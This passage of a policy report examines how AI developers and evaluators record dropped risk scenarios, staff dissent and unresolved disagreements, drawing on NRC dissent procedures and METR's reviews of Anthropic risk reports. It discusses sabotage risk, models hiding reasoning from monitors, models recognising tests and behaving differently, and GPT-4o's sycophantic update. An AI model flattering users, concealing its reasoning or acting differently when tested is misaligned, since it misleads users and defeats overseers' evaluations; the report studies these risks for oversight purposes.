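A full register could contain hundreds of entries. Keeping it would take time that assessors could spend on testing, and a developer could hide one serious scenario among many trivial ones. But assessors already do some of this work. The EU Code, for example, calls for developers to create scenarios for the systemic risks they identify.

One line is enough for most dropped scenarios. Assessors could reserve full entries for those that another assessor wanted to keep, that the developer had previously tracked, or that came close to the cut-off. The public version could group the rest, stating how many there are and, where estimates exist, their combined likelihood. Readers could then check whether many small risks add up to a large one.

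A register also creates legal evidence. TEPCO's 2008 estimate was central to the criminal case against its former executives, and lawyers might advise a developer not to record similar concerns. An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping its own register, so that the record does not depend entirely on the developer.

Some entries could help attackers, depending on why the assessors dropped the scenario. If an attack is physically impossible, publishing the idea does little harm. If the developer dropped it because a single safeguard would stop it, attackers can learn from the entry which safeguard to defeat. If the scenario fell outside the developer's framework, attackers may learn that nobody is looking for it.

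The public register can usually leave out how to carry out an attack, but for biological weapons even a short description may be too dangerous to publish. In that case, a developer could publish only the number of dropped scenarios and the general reasons for dropping them, and give the full entries to a government evaluator.

Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar distinction when they published their persuasion data. They released enough data for other researchers to reproduce their results, but only 24 of the thousands of transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share the rest, because many contain personal data and developers could use them to train more persuasive models.

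## Recording dissent inside the developer

A developer's risk report gives a single conclusion, even if some of the staff who worked on it thought the risk was higher. Anthropic's policy, for example, does not require the report to mention employees' criticisms of the draft. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether everyone accepted the conclusion or the chief executive adopted it over the objections of half the team. These objections matter because employees usually know more about the models than outside evaluators do.

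A formal dissent procedure turns an objection into a document that someone has to answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has used such procedures for decades. The NRC is a regulator, but its staff face a similar problem to an AI developer's staff when they think their own organisation has misjudged a risk.

### Two ways to dissent at the NRC

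Before the NRC issues a document, the responsible staff sign it to show that they agree. An employee who disagrees can file a "non-concurrence" under a management directive (NRC, 2020). Once the agency has adopted a position, staff can challenge it with a "differing professional opinion" under a second directive (NRC, 2023).

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What it challenges | A draft that staff are still signing off | A position the agency has already adopted |
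| Who may file | Employees who wrote, contributed to, reviewed or must sign the draft | Most employees, and contractors |
| Who decides | A senior manager, normally one level above the person who signs the document | Normally the head of the office that issued the document |
| Time allowed | The document's own schedule, which managers can extend | A goal of 135 business days |
| Next step | A differing professional opinion | An appeal, for employees only |
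| Public release | Management decides, after asking what the employee wants | Management decides, after asking what the employee wants |

An employee who files a non-concurrence writes down their reasons for objecting and proposes an alternative. The form then goes to everyone on the sign-off list, and colleagues who had already agreed can withdraw their agreement. Except in rare cases, the manager cannot sign the document until the agency has finished evaluating the objection.

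A differing professional opinion normally goes to a panel of three, and the employee can suggest members. The panel and the employee first agree on a summary of the issues, which makes it harder to answer a weaker objection than the one the employee raised. But the panel's recommendations do not bind the head of the office, who decides the case even though it challenges that office's own work. Appeals go to the agency's top manager or to the commissioners.

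This second route can take more than ten months, including 15 business days for an employee to appeal and a goal of another 77 for deciding the appeal. By then, Anthropic would normally have published a newer risk report. An AI developer would do better to copy the non-concurrence, which happens before publication.

The public sees only some of these disputes. The agency's public weekly report summarises a differing professional opinion only if management has released the case file. If a non-concurring employee signs after being persuaded or winning a change to the draft, the objection does not appear in the final document, so the procedure's successes are the hardest cases for outsiders to find.

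### Whether NRC staff trust the procedures

In 2000, an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General looked back at reviews of the differing-opinion programme from 1987, 1989 and 1994, all of which had found that staff still viewed the programme poorly because they feared reprisals. The office's later *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* was more favourable, describing that process as a valuable tool that generally worked as intended but could be improved.

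Surveys suggest that many employees would still avoid both routes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15% of the workforce would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The second figure is weaker evidence because it measures beliefs about colleagues. The advocacy group also reports that in 2015, 13% said fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of the law, a share that had risen every year since 2010.

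Renee Pedersen, a former manager of both programmes at the NRC, wrote a 100-page study of reprisal that the agency circulated internally in January 2018. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) made the findings public. According to Utility Dive, Pedersen's study included surveys from 2013 and 2016 of employees who had used the differing-opinion programme.

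The agency cited the study as one reason for revising both directives. It added "rapid resolution," in which a programme manager tries to settle the dispute informally before the formal process begins. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still recommended faster decisions and more ways to settle a case without escalating it.

Good rules also depend on the people in charge. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that President Trump fired an NRC commissioner who had spoken about the importance of the agency's independence, and that more than 400 people have left the agency since he took office. Written dissent can still help outsiders when an agency is under pressure. In a letter of 18 September 2026 about the NRC's rewrite of its safety rules, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked for non-concurrences that staff had filed. Overseers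 can request such records even if the agency never published them.

### Anthropic's published internal review

Anthropic has published at least one internal critique. Bowman and colleagues released their 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk with a review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and an external review by METR. Both sets of reviewers had seen evidence that the public report left out. They accepted the report's risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

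The report's main authors largely agreed with the reviews but did not share every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some disagreements, and chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

This shows that a developer can publish criticism by its own staff under their names. The case was easier than most, though, because Anthropic had asked these reviewers to find faults, so they took less personal risk than an engineer who objects uninvited, and because they accepted the overall conclusion. They also worked with the authors through several rounds of revision, so readers of the published review cannot see every objection that the authors resolved along the way.

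### The testers OpenAI overruled

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of internal doubt only after a release had gone wrong. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and called the decision to launch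 "the wrong call."

A strict dissent procedure might not have captured this warning. The NRC's form calls for reasons and proposed alternatives, but the testers had little more than an impression. Developers therefore need a way to record vague doubts, perhaps with one line on what seems wrong and what test might confirm it.

OpenAI promised to block future launches based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good. But it did not state how many testers had doubts or who overruled them. Readers also cannot judge from one failure how well the company weighs doubts in general. They need a record of every launch that testers objected to, including those that went well. If testers had objected to ten launches and only one had gone badly, overruling them might often have been reasonable, but if six had gone badly, the company would have had a serious problem.

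### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies.

The researchers replied publicly on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni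 said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In their letter, they said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

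These accounts do not settle the dispute. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company's November agreements included METR, but Korbak remained critical.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be an unwelcome critic. In OpenAI's favour, The Standard notes that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks later, so these posts do not rule out retaliation. OpenAI could help outsiders judge by stating which rule the researchers broke, what kind of information was involved, and whether it had treated other employees the same way.

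Whoever is right, if the remaining staff do not know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, their safest choice is to say little. Developers can reduce the fear of dismissal by giving staff written rules on what they may share, and by having someone outside management review the firing of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern.

Earlier disputes at OpenAI had already made some staff wary. In April 2024, the company reportedly fired two researchers over alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that year, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he also told Fortune that communications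 and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what OpenAI considered fit to publish.

Whistleblower protection matters most when an internal procedure fails. NRC employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general or to the US Office of Special Counsel, and they keep the right to take safety concerns to Congress after filing a dissent. AI company staff have had fewer dependable options. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Kokotajlo said he gave up equity in OpenAI to remain free to criticise it. The same article cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigation into Sam Altman's conduct. California's SB 53 now protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers, but its list of recipients does not include outside evaluators.

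### What a developer can publish without names

A developer can describe internal dissent without identifying anyone. The invented entry below is for a risk report whose authors concluded that a model was unlikely to sabotage research.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Staff asked to sign off | 24 |
| Dissents | 5, of which 2 were settled by changes to the report |
| Subject | Whether three weeks of monitoring records are enough to support the conclusion |
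| Answer given | The company extended the monitoring to six weeks and kept its conclusion |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive |
| Still in dispute | 3 staff think six weeks is too short |

The number of staff asked matters because five dissents among 24 people are a much larger share than five among 500. The entry also includes settled dissents, which the NRC's final documents leave out. If only two people work on a subject, even an anonymous entry could identify the dissenter, so the developer could combine several subjects or report the total for a whole year.

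A report of no dissents is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 staff sign off on a risk report, and each has an independent 5% chance of seriously disagreeing with it, so that five disagree on average. If only 15% of those who disagree are willing to file, as in the NRC survey, the chance that nobody files is (1 − 0.05 × 0.15)¹⁰⁰, or about 47%. If 80% are willing, it falls to (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. "No dissents" is therefore reassuring only if staff are willing to use the procedure. Developers can measure that willingness with an anonymous survey and publish the result beside the count. The NRC (2014) says it assesses its own dissent programmes and reports the results publicly.

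Readers can also look at what happens to the dissents. In a working procedure, some objections change a report, and the company responds to the reasons staff gave. If a company rejects every dissent in a sentence or two, or if dissenters leave much more often than their colleagues, the procedure probably has little effect in practice.

### Whether publication makes staff write less

Employees may hold back objections if they expect outsiders to read them, but the NRC's experience suggests that publication is not the main deterrent. NRC employees can ask the agency to keep a dissent out of public view, yet in surveys many said they would not file one, and the fear they reported was of reprisal at work. The comparison is rough because the surveys predate the current rules. Keeping a dissent from the public does little to protect its author from managers, who read it either way.

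Anthropic's internal reviewers also raised doubts in a document the company published. They may have softened their wording, and staff who object uninvited could react differently. Publication could also lead journalists to try to identify a dissenter, and lawyers to advise staff to raise concerns only in conversation. Tentative doubts like those of OpenAI's testers would probably be the first to disappear from the written record.

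A developer can keep drafts private and let each dissenter approve the description of their formal dissent or ask to have it left out. It can still publish the number of formal dissents and their general subjects. It can also run the same anonymous survey before and after it starts publishing, to check whether staff have become less willing to write down their concerns.

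## Writing up a disagreement that remains

Reviewers and developers settle many objections before either side publishes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 12 issues, some of them new, while an earlier draft listed 23. More than half of the original issues had therefore been removed by publication. The objections that remain need to be explained clearly enough for readers who did not follow the exchange.

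### The parts of a write-up

A good write-up has six parts. The examples below use the earlier hacking case, in which a developer measures 20%, an evaluator measures 55%, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards above 40%.

1. The disputed claim, in words both sides accept. "The model is good at hacking" is too vague. "With ten attempts at each task, the model completes more than 40% of the tasks" is specific enough for one side to be wrong.
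2. The kind of conflict: measurement, interpretation, scenarios, threshold or sufficiency of the evidence. This one looks like a conflict over measurement.
3. Each side's reasons. Each side should write its own, at similar length, and answer the other's best argument.
4. The evidence that would settle the dispute. Here it could be a new test with ten attempts per task, on terms that both sides accept before they see the result.
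5. The effect on the decision. If the evaluator is right, the developer owes stronger safeguards. If both sides would add those safeguards anyway, readers should know that too.
6. The date, with the version of the model, the version of the developer's report, and the evidence each side had seen.

Wording the claim usually takes the most work. In this example, the developer may have allowed one attempt per task, while the evaluator allowed ten. They could then accept each other's figures but still disagree about how many attempts a real attacker would make, and therefore about which figure to compare with the threshold. A new test would not settle that disagreement. If the two sides cannot agree on the wording, the report can print both versions and explain how they differ.

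Small objections do not need all six parts. One line is enough for an unclear definition that affects no conclusion.

### How METR separated conclusions from arguments

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments show why a reviewer should judge the conclusion and the argument separately. In all four reviews below, METR agreed that the risk was low, but its criticism varied widely.

| Review | Subject | Verdict on the level of risk | Main criticism |
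|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that it was low | Some of the reasoning may be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible | Tests of the model's behaviour may miss problems |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Agreed that it was very low, using other evidence | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
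| November 2026 | Automated research by Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Agreed that it was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

In October 2025, METR broke Anthropic's case into separate claims. Nine concerned particular paths to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. Three general claims applied to every path: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR graded the reasoning and information behind each claim, then stated whether it agreed.

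METR found no "critical" issues, meaning issues severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. It agreed with the claims about all nine paths but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and had no stable dangerous goals. Its main worry was that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing them in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The tests in the report would not reveal such goals. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR considered it unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

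These grades let readers see at once which objections matter most. But they apply only to the models under review, so a developer that reuses the argument for a more capable model should ask for new grades.

METR also wanted Anthropic to identify the evidence that, if wrong, would change the conclusion. A developer can do this before any dispute arises. If it writes that its conclusion depends on the model failing at tasks longer than an hour, a reviewer knows to test the model on those tasks.

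In March 2026, METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. The assessment looks for signs that a model acts against its developer's intentions. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested that similar behaviour might remain undetected.

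METR still agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. This record is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but no developer has such a record when deciding whether to release a new model. A reviewer who agrees with a conclusion should therefore state which evidence came from the developer's report and which from elsewhere.

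### The May review and the scenario Anthropic missed

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In May, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the main fields.

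METR raised several objections to the argument, and each calls for a different response. METR thought Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. A better survey could meet this objection. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no," a mistake it could simply correct.

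METR's third objection was that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before it could automate the work fully. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this is dangerous because each model helps to build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to check that the new model is safe. A better survey about full automation would not have addressed this scenario, which by November was the main subject of METR's dispute with Anthropic.

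If METR had published only its agreement that the risk was very low, readers would have missed its criticism, but with the criticism alone they might have thought Opus 4.6 was dangerous. A reviewer can avoid both mistakes by saying in the first paragraph whether the conclusion is right and whether the report supports it.

### Why METR keeps its review of the original text

Developers often revise a report after reading a review of it. In both March and May, METR published one review of the text it first received and another of a revised text, each with an appendix on the differences. Both times it told readers to refer to the first review, explaining that it covers the report "as originally received."

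The original review is worth keeping for other reasons too. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, so the original text is better evidence than the corrected text of how well the company understood the risk at the time. The original review also shows what METR contributed as the outside reviewer. If METR had published only a review of the corrected text, readers might have thought Anthropic had got everything right without help. And if a developer could make criticism disappear by revising its report, it would have less reason to write a careful first version.

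The disadvantage is that readers may hold an old criticism against a text that no longer contains the flaw. A reviewer can prevent this by marking each objection as fixed, partly fixed or still open in the latest version. Revision does not always end the dispute. In its updated review in May, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR took a different approach in October 2025, when it published a single review of the final text and gave the number of issues in an earlier draft. This is easier to read, but readers can't learn from a count what the earlier problems were or whether the developer found them hard to fix. For an important report, a short list of settled objections would be worth the extra page.

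Readers also need to know whether the developer changed the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, put this information at the top. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic redacted nothing, that they did not change their conclusions, and that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes. They also disclosed that they relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so readers know not to treat the review as an independent investigation of the models.

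### The dispute over a twofold speed-up

The November case is harder to write up because the two sides nearly agreed on the numbers and some of their statements concerned different dates. It began with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which has a public and a private version.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than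 two."

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not necessarily false, but readers could not tell that Anthropic thought the opposite was plausible. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Anthropic could have avoided much of this criticism by writing that the speed-up was probably a little less than twofold but might be more.

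Later system cards gave other figures. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7, and METR's estimate rose to about 1.9 when it included newer internal models. Because the September figure is a minimum, 1.7, 1.9 and 1.97 are all consistent with it, so these figures do not show that the speed-up rose from 1.5 to 1.9 times within weeks.

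METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its own conclusions. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

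The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

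METR also based its overall judgement of "about twice" on interviews and on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

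On the same day, METR published its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's estimate of 1.9 includes internal models that finished training as late as September or October. Anthropic could therefore have been right in July that the speed-up was below two, even if it was above two by October. The figure of 1.97 is better evidence about the August report because METR calculated it from what Anthropic had written at the time.

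### What "twice as fast" is compared with

Anthropic, METR and outside commentators all wrote about a doubling, but they did not all compare the same things. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast the same work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

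For the threshold, the wording of Anthropic's policy matters most. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and requires AI to be a plausible cause. Rodriguez describes the same threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Unlike Cotra's summary, this wording seems to require AI to cause the whole doubling.

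An illustrative calculation, which is not METR's, shows how much this matters. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes exactly 80% of the increase. AI's share of the increase is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and adding only that share to the earlier rate gives a speed-up of 1.72 times.

We can also compare today's progress with what it would be without AI. The other causes account for 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the rate without AI would be 1.18. Today's rate of 1.9 is about 1.61 times that. The table repeats both calculations for the two ends of METR's confidence interval.

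| Comparison | If progress is 1.5 times as fast | If 1.9 times | If 2.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress against the earlier rate | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.80 |
| Earlier rate plus AI's share of the increase | 1.40 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| All progress against today's rate without AI | 1.36 | 1.61 | 2.06 |

None of the comparisons reaches two at METR's central benchmark estimate, and all of them do at the top of the interval. The choice of comparison affects the answer only when total progress is between 2 and about 2.67 times the earlier rate. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" is at the bottom of that range. For AI's share alone to double the earlier rate, total progress must be 2.25 times that rate, because 1 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 2.

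If Cotra's summary of the policy is right, the first row applies. In that case, the figure of 1.72 doesn't show that Anthropic is safely below its threshold, because AI has to be a plausible cause of the doubling but doesn't have to account for all of it.

The earlier rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 20% faster than the average for that period, the policy would call for comparing against the faster rate, and METR's 1.9 would fall to 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6.

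Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this project or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This small difference matters because, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all its internal AI development by the time it crosses the threshold. If it has already done so, any of these measures that are not in place are late.

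Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This doesn't conflict with METR's "about twice," because the polls measured the speed of people's work, while METR measured how fast the models improved.

Cotra explains how both could be roughly right. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. Suppose each previously contributed half of all progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress requires tripling the contribution from efficiency, from 0.5 to 1.5. Finding more efficient methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, these two matter equally, so tripling the rate through researchers' work alone takes 3², or 9, times as much work. Cotra puts the likely range at about 4 to 9 times,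 then raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find.

This calculation depends on several rough assumptions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But the calculation shows why anyone writing up a disagreement has to state what each side measured before saying that two figures conflict.

### The November dispute as an entry

The table presents the dispute in the form described above. The wording of the claim and the proposed tests are suggestions, and neither Anthropic nor METR has endorsed them.

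| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Disputed claim | By 15 July 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at least twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to its research, and AI was plausibly a substantial cause. |
| Kind of conflict | Measurement, and the wording of the threshold |
| Anthropic's position in August | The speed-up was significant but not yet twofold. The private version adds that it could plausibly be more than twofold. |
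| METR's position in November | The models had plausibly crossed the threshold. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. |
| What both accept | The catastrophic risk from these models was low. |
| What could settle it | Anthropic names the earlier period it uses for comparison, and both sides calculate the speed-up against it, with and without unreleased models. |
| Effect on the decision | It affects when stronger security and monitoring are due, but not the shared view that the risk was low. |
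| Date | Anthropic's report is from August 2026 and METR's review from 5 November. METR had evidence up to 29 October. |

The line on what both sides accept lets readers see that the practical question is whether certain protections should already be in place. Without it, they could easily think the dispute was about whether Anthropic's models were about to cause a catastrophe.

Further evidence might not settle the dispute. If the new calculation gave 1.9 with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, both sides could keep their positions. Anthropic's policy would then need a rule for uncertain results, such as treating the threshold as crossed when there is at least a 30% chance that it has been. The right percentage depends on how much caution the company owes the public, which can't be determined from benchmark results.

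### Disagreement within METR and Anthropic

Neither organisation had a single view. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought progress was about twice as fast. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain.

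"Not unanimous" could describe one person who preferred 1.8 or a third of the team who saw no lasting acceleration. A team can give readers more information by publishing each member's estimate without names. If eight people estimated between 1.8 and 2.2 and two estimated 1.3, for example, readers could see both the majority view and the main alternative, and could ask why the two disagreed.

A team member can also publish separately. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analysed Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that, if the code was of equal quality and length, AI coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. At the top of the note, he wrote that the assumptions and conclusion were his own opinion, that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the maths but no other person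 had. A two-sentence label like this helps keep journalists from reporting one employee's estimate as the organisation's finding.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's leaders, wrote on 5 November that many of the conclusions in METR's assessment matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement, reprinted by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

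To answer METR properly in that analysis, Anthropic has to name the earlier period it uses for comparison, include its unreleased models, and explain how it separates AI's contribution from other causes. It should also say whether it still stands by the August sentence as a description of July. If Anthropic gives only a new overall figure, readers will not know why it differs from METR's.

### How the developer should respond

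To avoid agreeing with a review in general and then ignoring most of its recommendations, a developer can answer them one by one. OpenAI's August 2025 paper on its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, lists which outside recommendations the company adopted and which it declined.

The declined items are the most useful part of a list of recommendations, because they are disagreements that remain after the developer has heard the advice. The number adopted can mislead. A developer could accept ten wording changes, decline the one expensive test that mattered, and still report adopting 10 of 11 recommendations. The reviewer should therefore mark how important each recommendation is before the developer answers.

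The reviewer also needs a chance to reply, because a recommendation marked "adopted" may have been adopted only in a weaker form. The table applies this format to recommendations and objections from METR's May 2026 review, but the responses and replies are invented.

| METR's point | Developer's response | Reviewer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Survey more staff about their use of the model | Adopted. The next survey will go to every research team. | Resolved |
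| Offer more detailed answer options | Adopted. Staff can now choose from five levels of speed-up instead of answering yes or no. | Resolved |
| Report other evidence that could reveal progress earlier | Declined for the public report, because the data would help competitors. Reviewers will receive it. | Partly resolved. The public still cannot check the conclusion. |
| Consider acceleration before full automation | Partly adopted. The report now describes the scenario but gives no estimate of the risk. | Still open |

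Readers can learn more from such a table than from a statement that the developer welcomed the feedback. The last two rows would go into the developer's next risk report, with the date each objection first appeared. An objection that stays open through three reports deserves more attention than a new one, because the developer has had time to answer it.

A developer may have good reasons to decline. A test may cost too much for what it would reveal, or the reviewer may have misunderstood the system. The developer should state the reason in enough detail for the reviewer to contest it, just as assessors should when they drop a scenario.

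### Leaving out ways around safeguards

A write-up should tell readers what the two sides disagree about without telling an attacker how to exploit it. In March 2026, METR objected that tests might miss misbehaviour if the model recognised them. Readers need to know this to judge a test that found no misbehaviour, but they don't need the exact features that helped the model recognise a test, which could help a developer train a model to look safer than it is.

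The field on what would settle the dispute needs particular care, because a precise description of a test can also serve as instructions for an attack. Suppose an evaluator doubts that a filter blocks all dangerous questions about biology. The evaluator can safely publish the statement "The two sides will run 200 new questions chosen by an outside biologist, and the evaluator will accept the filter if it blocks at least 198." The evaluator cannot safely publish the questions themselves or a description of the wording that got past the filter last time, but can give those to the developer and, where the law or a contract allows it, to a government evaluator.

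## Redacting a report without hiding the disagreement

Redaction can hide a disagreement even when both sides have documented it. If a developer removes the evidence behind an evaluator's objection, readers know about the objection but cannot judge it. If the developer removes the objection too, the two sides appear to agree. Whoever redacts a report should have a specific reason for each removal, and a separate reason for hiding that there was a disagreement.

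### Grounds for redaction

The table gives a test for each common ground, and what the public version can usually keep.

| Ground | Example | Test | What can usually stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A way past a monitoring system that the developer has not yet fixed | Would it save an attacker real work? | How serious the weakness is, and whether the assessors agree about it |
| Public safety | A step in making a pathogen | Could someone use it to cause serious harm, even after the developer fixes the model? | The dispute over how much the model helps |
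| Trade secrets | A new training method | Could a competitor use it to build or improve a product? | The method's effect on the risk |
| Personal or customer data | A customer's conversation with a model | Could a reader identify the person or company? | A description without identifying details |
| Legal privilege | A lawyer's advice about an incident | Is it a communication with a lawyer, or a fact that someone also told a lawyer? | The facts |
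| A third party's confidence | A supplier's security design | Did the developer promise secrecy before the assessment, and has it asked to be released from the promise? | The fact that the evaluator relied on it |

Embarrassment is not a legitimate ground, because almost any unfavourable finding would meet it.

A company can easily stretch legal privilege by asking its lawyers to run an investigation and then treating everything the investigators learn as privileged. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers, not the underlying facts. An engineer's email to a lawyer about a disabled monitoring system may therefore be privileged, but the fact that someone disabled the system is not.

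Trade secrets are the hardest case, because information that helps readers judge the risk can also help rivals. A person familiar with past dealings with developers told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, rivals would like to know how much computing power went into a new model, and an evaluator needs the same figure to decide whether safety evidence from an older model still applies. The developer could publish a range, such as "two to five times as much as the previous model," instead of deleting the figure.

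### METR's four criteria

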